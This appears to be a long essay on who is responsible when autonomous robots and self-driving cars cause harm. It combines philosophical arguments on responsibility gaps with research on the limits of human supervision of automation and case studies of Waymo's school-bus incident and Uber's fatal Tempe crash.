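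Suppose the home had assigned a nurse, Amir, to watch eight of these robots on screens, with a button to stop each one. Ruth stands up, the robot sets off half a second later, and she falls before he can press the button. He knew about her tablet, but nobody had told him that the robot had changed its pace. The home now has a supervisor to name when Ruth's daughter asks who was responsible. But Amir, like the engineers in the original argument, had too little control and knowledge to be to blame. If the home blames him anyway, he is a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system he had little control over.

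He would be to blame for Ruth's fall if the robot had waited for his approval before setting off and he had given it while she was visibly swaying. He would also bear some of the blame if he had watched the robot hurry people all week without reporting it, even though he could not have stopped it in the half-second before she fell. Supervision makes someone responsible only when the supervisor has enough control and knowledge, either in the moment or over a longer period.

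Matthias doubts that supervisors can often have this much control. A machine may have information that the person lacks, or it may work too fast for her to follow. Supervision may also cost too much. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no specialist. He says nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

This is an overstatement. An expert elsewhere could check only the doubtful diagnoses, and the care home could have a person walk only with residents who have just started a new medicine. But Matthias has identified a real difficulty, because the more closely the home supervises its robots, the less staff time it saves. It bought them to free its staff for other work, and it would lose that benefit if a nurse had to accompany each robot.

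If Amir could not do what his role required, Ruth's daughter should ask who gave him that role. A manager who puts one nurse in charge of eight screens controls the arrangement and can easily foresee that he will miss things. So even if Amir is not responsible, someone further up the organisation may be.

Companies have an incentive to hold the human supervisor responsible and look no further. Nyholm compares two crashes from 2016. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus, the company accepted some of the responsibility. After a driver died in a Tesla running on Autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was always "in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's answer makes sense if the driver is an active supervisor who would take over when necessary. But calling someone an active supervisor doesn't make him one, and whether he had a fair chance to prevent the harm depends largely on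 how the company designed the system.

### Could the robot itself be to blame?

Miller denies that existing robots are moral agents, because they do not care about anyone and cannot recognise moral considerations. An engineer could reply that a future robot might have whatever is missing. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, try to rebut this reply. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, but argue that the robot might still not be responsible because of how it got these capacities.

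Their argument relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she loves it. Her colleague Beth values many other things more, so their dean secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. Hakli and Mäkelä think that an engineered robot is in a similar position to Beth. The care robot, for example, did not choose to value punctuality. Even a robot that learns needs an initial goal to make it act at all, and it cannot get rid of that goal.

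One objection is that people don't choose their starting points either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of outside influence matters, not the mere fact of it. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary and later rejects that life. He could abandon the values he grew up with, whereas the robot can't abandon its goal.

This is a good reason not to blame any present robot, but it doesn't rule out responsible robots in the future. Evolution gave humans some drives they can't get rid of, such as the aversion to pain, yet people can still be responsible for what they do. If engineers built a robot that could examine and reject nearly all its values, as the mercenary did, it would be hard to explain why its origins still mattered so much.

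Perhaps the robot and the nurse could be responsible together, as a single agent made up of both. Hakli and Mäkelä discuss such hybrid agents in a later paper, and their earlier discussion of human groups shows the difficulty. They argue that it is unfair to hold a group morally responsible in its own right, because its members give it its purpose and control everything it does. They acknowledge that this argument does not fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control. In a hybrid, the nurse would control her own contribution but not all of the robot's. Telling Ruth's daughter that "the care team" was responsible would not help her much, because she would still need to know which of its human members could have acted differently.

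In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) sets a much lower standard for responsibility. When people praise and blame each other, they mostly respond to behaviour, because they can't observe motives. Praise and blame also work largely by conditioning. A child learns to keep promises partly because breaking them brings disapproval, and an adult may keep them for the same reason. Gogoshin concludes that these practices require only that people can follow moral rules reliably. A robot that could do that would be responsible enough to count as a member of the moral community, even without consciousness or moral insight.

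Gogoshin is right that philosophers often demand more of robots than anyone demands of neighbours, but this account doesn't give Ruth's daughter anyone to blame. Gogoshin concedes that a robot could not feel guilt, and that people might see no point in blaming one even for a mass killing. They would hold the humans behind the robot responsible where they could. Gogoshin replies that someone can be responsible even when actively blaming them would be inappropriate. That may be true, but the gap in the original argument is that there is nobody it would be fitting to blame, and a robot that is responsible only in Gogoshin's sense would not fill it.

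To deal with the shortfall, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that would make amends on behalf of those who cannot. They would serve people harmed by robots and people harmed by humans who cannot answer for what they did. The proposal is sensible, and it would help Ruth whether or not the robot counts as responsible.

### The wish to punish somebody

The philosopher John Danaher calls a related problem the retribution gap. When something goes badly wrong, people want to punish whoever deserves it. If a robot caused the harm, they may find that it is not a suitable target for punishment and that no human is fully responsible either. Danaher warns that they may then look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong.

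A retribution gap can exist even when there is no responsibility gap. Suppose the manager was slightly careless in not asking how the robot would deal with changes in residents' health. She is to blame, and a reprimand might be the right response. Ruth's daughter may want something much harsher because the injury was so serious. The manager is then responsible, but neither she nor anyone else deserves the punishment the daughter wants.

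Danaher's prediction assumes that people won't be satisfied with punishing a robot. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions this, citing a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players needed to find seven objects to win, and researchers designed the game so that everyone would succeed, but Robovie insisted that each player had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree. None held a vending machine accountable, while most held a human fully accountable. The researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, but 71 per cent of the players believed it was acting alone. The experiment suggests that people can feel wronged by a robot, but it doesn't show that they would want to punish one for a serious injury such as a broken hip.

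*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also defends punishing robots, though only future ones that could recognise moral considerations and respond to criticism. Such a robot would have what the essay calls "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong act and leads the robot to revise how it judges similar situations. People could disable or destroy a robot to express condemnation, and other robots could learn from its example. The essay concedes that such treatment might not strictly count as punishment if the robot can't suffer. It argues against Sparrow that suffering in human punishment is valuable only for the good it does, such as teaching people not to reoffend, and that robots could learn the same lesson without suffering.

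But if the only purpose of punishment is to correct behaviour, there are more direct ways to correct a robot. The company could change the care robot's software that night and send the same correction to all 500 machines. The essay acknowledges that designers could make robots that learn just by being told of their mistakes. Punishing the robot might still comfort Ruth's family, but it could also encourage them to stop asking what the company and the manager did.

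### Four gaps instead of one

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four separate problems. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with the culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain what happened to those it affected. The nurse, for example, might be unable to tell Ruth's daughter why the robot set off when it did. A public accountability gap is a similar problem for public bodies. A council that runs the home might be unable to explain its use of the robots to the citizens who pay for them. In an active responsibility gap, people don't recognise their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. This would happen if everyone at the home assumed that checking on the robot was somebody else's job.

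These gaps need different remedies. Better records of the robot's movements would help the nurse explain the fall, even if nobody was to blame for it. Giving a particular person the time and information to review the robot's behaviour each week would close the active gap. It would also make a future culpability gap less likely, because that person would be to blame if they neglected the reviews and someone was hurt as a result. Arrangements like this are a starting point for meaningful human control over robots.

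Some philosophers have suggested that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. For example, the director of the company that owns the home might promise to answer for every fall. This would give Ruth's daughter someone to question and encourage the director to ask hard questions before buying the robots. But promising to answer for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. If the director had taken every reasonable precaution, blaming him would be no fairer than blaming Amir.

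Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks people's ways of holding each other responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with learning machines. As Gogoshin explains, Tigard draws on a theory that separates three kinds of responsibility, according to whether an act reflects an agent's character, its regard for other people, or its judgement about what to do. An agent may be responsible in one of these ways without the others, and Tigard suggests that some machines could partly qualify as responsible.

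He is right that people can do more in response to harm than blame an individual. They can demand an explanation, insist on repairs or stop using the machine. But these responses do not rule out a culpability gap. If everybody connected with Ruth's fall took proper care, nobody deserves blame for it.

### Must somebody be to blame?

The remaining premise is that somebody *ought* to be responsible. In one of Matthias's own examples, a technician on Earth is steering a rover on Mars when it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the signal delay. Matthias says that nobody is at fault and that society bears the cost. He then imagines that the rover was steering itself with software that had learned from experience, and he treats this as a responsibility gap. But if everyone was equally careful in both cases, it is not clear why somebody should be responsible for the second loss and not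 the first.

One explanation is that a robot's behaviour looks like a choice. If a human assistant had hurried Ruth, people would ask what the assistant was thinking, and it is natural to ask the same about the robot. But the case for a gap also depends on the claim that a robot cannot make blameworthy choices. If so, the robot's error is more like a brake failure than an assistant's impatience, and people accept that brakes sometimes fail without anyone being at fault.

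Köhler takes this view, and would call the harm an accident rather than a responsibility gap if the risk was low and everyone took due care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related argument about weapons, according to The Gradient. They think using autonomous weapons can be just if the weapons endanger non-combatants less than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as the technology allows. Similarly, nobody is to blame when engineers rightly build a bridge to survive the worst storm in 500 years and the worst storm in 1,000 years destroys it.

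By this standard, Ruth's fall could be an accident. Suppose human assistants cause two serious falls in every 100,000 walks, the robot causes one, and nobody could have reduced the robot's rate further at reasonable cost. Replacing the assistants with the robot would then have made residents safer. The Gradient objects that the same reasoning would excuse a war crime by a soldier from an exceptionally well-trained battalion. But we blame the soldier because he could have recognised that the act was wrong and refused to do it. The objection applies only to robots that can do the same, and the care robot cannot.

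Sparrow has a stronger reply. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for a death. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks using them treats enemies like vermin, as though their lives did not matter enough for anyone to answer for taking them. This is persuasive when people use a weapon to kill. But a care home uses a robot to help its residents, so an unforeseeable fall does not show the same disrespect.

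Still, if nobody is ever to blame for the care robots' mistakes, people have less reason to be careful, and the company could learn to describe every fall as an accident. Whether Ruth's fall was one depends on what the company tested, what it told the manager, and what the manager asked. Even if everyone did what they should have, the home would still owe Ruth an explanation and good care while she recovers, and the law might require somebody to compensate her.

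## Can a human supervisor do what the role demands?

Ruth fell half a second after the care robot set off. Amir, the nurse watching eight robots on screens, could not have pressed the stop button in time. Most people would excuse him, on the principle that nobody deserves blame for not doing something they couldn't do.

Harry Frankfurt challenged a closely related principle with cases in which someone willingly does wrong without knowing that they have no alternative. Suppose Amir has plenty of time to stop the robot but decides to let Ruth fall because he dislikes her. Unknown to him, the stop button is broken, so he could not have saved her, yet he is clearly to blame for something. The natural answer is that he is to blame for not trying to stop the robot, since he could have tried, rather than for failing to stop it. An employer can therefore fairly expect a supervisor to try, but not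 to carry out a rescue that faulty equipment or lack of time makes impossible.

To prevent a harm, a supervisor needs attention, understanding, time and the power to act, and she can fail for lack of any one of them. Amir might be looking at another screen, or he might see the robot set off quickly without knowing that this was unusual. He might understand what is happening half a second too late, or have a button that only sends a message to the maintenance desk. Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, argues that a person's responsibility for a machine's actions depends on how well she can supervise it, so psychological research on monitoring should help to set the limits of that responsibility. Given that research, employers have little reason to assume that a person can supervise a robot just because they have hired her to do it.

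### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job partly because they think human operators are unreliable. But they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, and expect her to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which people keep by practising. An operator who used to run the plant by hand gets little practice once a computer runs it. When she has to step in, something has already gone wrong, so she needs to be more skilled than before. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would never have learned those skills.

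Watching the computer is also difficult. If engineers installed it because it makes better decisions, faster and with more information, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. She can only judge roughly whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn so little from the job.

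Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, similarly argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and be able to take over. People who rarely need to act tend to lose situation awareness. The usual account of situation awareness also comes from Endsley's work, and *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling fleets of drones, summarises it as perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

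A more reliable robot can be safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a robot makes ten serious errors a year and its supervisor catches eight, so two cause harm. Engineers improve the robot until it makes one error a year, but the supervisor, who now has almost nothing to do, catches only 40 per cent of them. On average 0.6 errors a year cause harm, less than a third as many as before. But the supervisor is now half as likely to catch any given error, so an employer who judges her by her old record will judge her unfairly.

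### Watching, taking over and trusting

The classic evidence on attention comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In an experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The task was duller than most real jobs, but supervising a machine that almost never fails can be nearly as dull, and its failures are far rarer than Mackworth's double jumps.

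Cañas cites interviews with 12 specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), who almost unanimously named people's poor monitoring as the main obstacle to automation meeting expectations.

An alarm can bring a supervisor's attention back, but she then needs time to take control. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking control back from an automated car. The average times in these studies ranged from less than one second to almost 20, but most were a few seconds, and their mean was a little under three. A car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover, and when the warning was a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower if they had been holding a phone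 or tablet.

These averages probably make supervisors look more capable than they are. Takeover time is usually measured until the driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel, and she may do any of these before she understands what is happening. The averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. Someone supervising a robot from another part of the building, or from overseas, also has to work out where the robot is before she can do anything useful.

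A supervisor's performance also depends on what the alarm requires. Cañas describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen that compared two kinds of alarm in an automated car. One required the driver to take control. The other required the driver to indicate whether the car was properly correcting its own error. Drivers responded faster and more accurately to the first. Judging a machine's response seems to take more thought than acting, even though it may look easier.

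The supervisor may also believe the machine when it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, from errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested both with students doing a simulated flying task. Some had only gauges, which were always accurate, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with gauges alone. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

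Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent. Even the most experienced probably did much worse than they would have done without any advice.

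People don't always defer to machines. The students who inspected rectangles for Douer and Meyer overruled a good classifier so often that they lost points. Whether people defer too much or too little, the problem is that they are bad at judging when to trust the machine, and a supervisor adds something only if she can judge this well.

### One person and several robots

Companies save little by paying one person to watch one robot, so they want each supervisor to handle several. Researchers estimate how many robots a supervisor can manage with a figure called fan-out. *FleetScape* explains it in terms of how long a robot stays active and how long a person must interact with it. In its simplest form, fan-out is the active time divided by the interaction time. If a hospital robot works for five minutes at a stretch and each stretch takes 30 seconds of a supervisor's attention, the estimate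 is ten robots.

That estimate assumes that no two robots need the supervisor at once. If each of ten robots needs her 10 per cent of the time, at random, there is a 61 per cent chance that when one needs her, at least one of the other nine does too. With five robots, the chance is 34 per cent, which is still high if a delay could hurt somebody. Requests also tend to come at the same time because they share a cause, as when San Francisco's traffic lights failed.

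In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated driverless cars through motorway roadworks. Between one and four cars requested help at the same moment, and participants had two minutes to deal with them all. As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload rating rose from 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one car to 9.5 with four. The software could send up to seven requests at once, but the researchers stopped at four because pilot tests showed that four was already very demanding.

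The participants were aged 18 to 28 and had never done this work, so trained staff would probably do better. But the simulation had no signal delay, and nobody had to work a whole shift. Colley and colleagues also studied a kind of help in which the car still handles braking and collision avoidance, and a missed request caused a traffic jam. Missing a warning from one of Amir's robots could leave someone with a broken hip.

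Hospitals already have this problem with heart monitors. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes central stations that display dozens of readings from many patients at once. During an emergency in a nearby room, the staff can be so occupied that nobody is effectively monitoring the rest of the unit, even though a rota would still show a nurse in charge of every patient.

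### The school bus in Austin

Waymo's remote agents avoid several of these difficulties because they don't watch cars for hours waiting for something to go wrong, and each request goes to one available agent. But an incident in Austin, Texas, shows that responding to a car's request can fail too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

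At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms, which are hinged stop signs, were extended. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required drivers on both sides to wait. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

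An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anybody.

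The car's software had enough information to stop and ask the right question, but evidently not enough to answer it. It is less clear what the agent knew, because the NTSB has not said what the video showed, how long the agent looked at it or why they answered "No". The car was stationary, so the agent did not face an imminent collision, and their answer clearly could affect what the car did. Whether they deserve blame depends on the other two requirements, attention and understanding. The agent was careless if they glanced at a clear picture of a bus with its lights flashing, but may not have been if the video was blurred or they misunderstood the question.

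Waymo knew its cars had a problem with school buses. It had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. According to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, the school district said five of those passes happened in November, after an earlier update meant to solve the problem. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law, and Waymo refused. So the company had far more reason than the agent to expect trouble when one of its cars met a school bus.

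The car was doing what the law required until the agent answered "No," so a person introduced an error into a situation the machine was handling safely. The car might not have kept waiting without the answer, since Waymo's cars had stopped for a bus and then driven on in earlier incidents. But the arrangement was supposed to make the car safer, and this time it produced a wrong answer that favored driving on.

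The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are more believable when an agent suggests a path, which the software can compare with what the sensors detect, than when an agent tells the car whether a bus has its signals on. The car requests that help because its software can't tell, so it has no reliable information of its own to check the answer against.

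Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Most of the worry about licences and delay has been about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan. The stop arms were out the whole time, so a brief signal delay is unlikely to explain the agent's answer.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, since the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

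Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* (2026) reports that the NTSB was looking into another case in Austin, on 25 March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator began examining on 9 November whether the December recall had worked. The regulator said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the new software. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

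Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, and School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district has recorded thousands of such violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. This is a reason to want driverless cars that obey the rule, but also to avoid assuming that a human's answer is the safe one.

### Making the job possible

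Engineers can reply that these failures show that organisations design supervision badly, not that people cannot do it. The roadworks experiment gives them some good evidence. Participants rated their workload at 6.1 out of 20 when they chose from paths the car offered, compared with 9.7 when they drew the path themselves. They also left fewer cars waiting when they chose from offered paths. The improvement is about as large as the difference between handling four cars and handling one, but it requires the car to be able to offer at least one good path.

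Warnings delivered by touch may also help supervisors. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that people monitoring ground vehicles and drones rated their situation awareness higher with touch cues than with a visual display alone, with no increase in workload. However, someone can feel well informed while missing a hazard.

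One person can also manage a whole team of robots if they need little attention. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a single supervisor running robots in an underground exploration contest. A redesigned interface put each robot's most important information in one place and reduced the need to switch between programs, and the supervisor could send out six robots in under a minute each. The contest tested the equipment hard, but losing a robot would not have injured anyone.

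Training changes how people supervise, though not always in ways that suit the job. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and step in when they thought it was in trouble. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself, which makes sense in a tunnel, where an unnecessary intervention wastes time. In a care home, the same patience could let somebody fall. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that supervisors need training for the specific harm they are there to prevent. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on simulators.

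Organisations can also limit workload by sending each problem to the person best placed to solve it. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, did this for a nursing robot that fetches medicines. Their software estimates each person's abilities from past performance, then weighs these against how urgent the problem is and how busy everyone is. In simulations with one person on site and one working remotely, the pair solved 95 per cent of problems in time, compared with 78 per cent under random assignment. The method also did better in a study with real participants. Random assignment is easy to beat, however, because even without the software a sensible manager would ask the person on site to pick up a box that the robot cannot grip.

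Waymo already does much of what this research recommends. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company says its agents train on recordings of real events, retrain every six months, and can log out whenever they are tired. Tesla's letter describes shifts of about seven and a half hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. A single wrong answer doesn't show that such measures fail, because even an excellent programme would produce some errors among so many requests. Waymo gives no error rate in its letter, so outsiders can't tell how good its programme is.

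The letter also says that Waymo judges agents on correctness and handling time, and that it immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake until they have retrained. Measuring speed is reasonable when a passenger is stuck at a junction. But when the question is about a school bus, it could encourage an agent to answer before looking properly, although nobody has shown that this happened in Austin.

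A better design could allow for one error being more dangerous than the other. If an agent wrongly says that a bus has its signals on, the car waits for no reason, but if the agent wrongly says they are off, the car may hit a child. Waymo could have the car keep waiting after an agent answers "No" until a second agent agrees. If each agent is wrong once in 100 answers and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, since a blurred picture could mislead them both.

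A simpler option is to avoid asking an agent at all. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo should treat stopped school buses as outside its cars' operating domain until it can prove to school districts that it has solved the problem. The cars would avoid places where buses are loading, and would shut down safely if they met one. Passengers would have fewer taxis during the school run, but no child's safety would depend on an agent in Michigan giving the right answer.

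## Who is blamed when a supervised robot does harm?

Amir had no chance to prevent Ruth's fall, but her daughter would naturally blame him before the engineers, who were nowhere near.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares someone in Amir's position to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because people go on thinking the machine is sound and come to see the nearest human operator as the faulty part. Elish writes more about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, than about who is legally liable. But those perceptions can affect the law through press coverage and official reports.

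### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish drew the idea from two accidents in highly automated systems. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of water that helped cool the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

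Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the managers, who had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble. Workers had also taken shortcuts when testing the valves, following instructions that saved the managers time and money.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. The stall warning stopped when the nose was very high and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all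 228 people on board.

French investigators listed the warning systems and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Elish also points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially be said to have failed.

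Elish accepts that the plant's operators made things worse and that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, but objects that operators get a disproportionate share of the blame. "Human error" usually means the operator's error, though people also designed the control room and decided when to replace the sensors.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, since the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The public also learned of the overdoses almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely to form right after a dramatic accident, before anyone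 has traced its cause.

Elish's concept is difficult to apply. It holds that people *misattribute* responsibility to the operator, and judging whether they have requires first deciding how much the operator deserved. An operator might have had plenty of control and still carry blame that others should share.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) calls the car "fully autonomous", even though it relied on her to brake in an emergency.

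The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
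| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez takes over | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

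The engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit. The engineers had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

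While the car was moving, Vasquez spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

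Uber had removed most of the other protections. It disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking because that system's radar might have interfered with the test equipment. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. It filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, so Uber should have planned for a crossing like Herzberg's.

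The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax regulation of testing. By law the board investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign fault, but readers can easily mistake a "probable cause" for a verdict.

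### One defendant

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. A year later Sheila Polk, a prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her office handled the case because the prosecutors responsible for Tempe had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), her office gave no further explanation. In the same letter, Polk recommended that the police investigate the driver further (BusinessLIVE, *Uber found not criminally liable for fatal self-driving car crash*, 2019).

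Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, saying of the crash, "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers also said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. This differed from the NTSB's account, but because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the two.

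What distracted her affects how much blame she deserves. If she was watching television, she was neglecting her job for entertainment. If she was reading work messages, she was still failing to watch the road, but her employer had some part in distracting her.

On either account, she fits Elish's concept only in part. She had several seconds to act, whereas Amir had half a second. The NTSB calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. That would be a strong excuse for a driver whose mind wandered, but a weak one for a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone against company rules.

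But if the distraction was typical, Uber's managers should have expected it from some of their drivers. Vasquez had more control over those last seconds, but the managers had far more control over whether a driver's lapse would kill somebody, because they could have kept the second employee or watched the recordings.

Uber faced some consequences, settling with Herzberg's family and closing its Arizona test programme (Meyer, 2019). Polk's decision does not contradict the NTSB's findings, because a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime. Still, only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, faced criminal punishment. She deserved blame, but she also served as a crumple zone by taking some of the blame that other people deserved.

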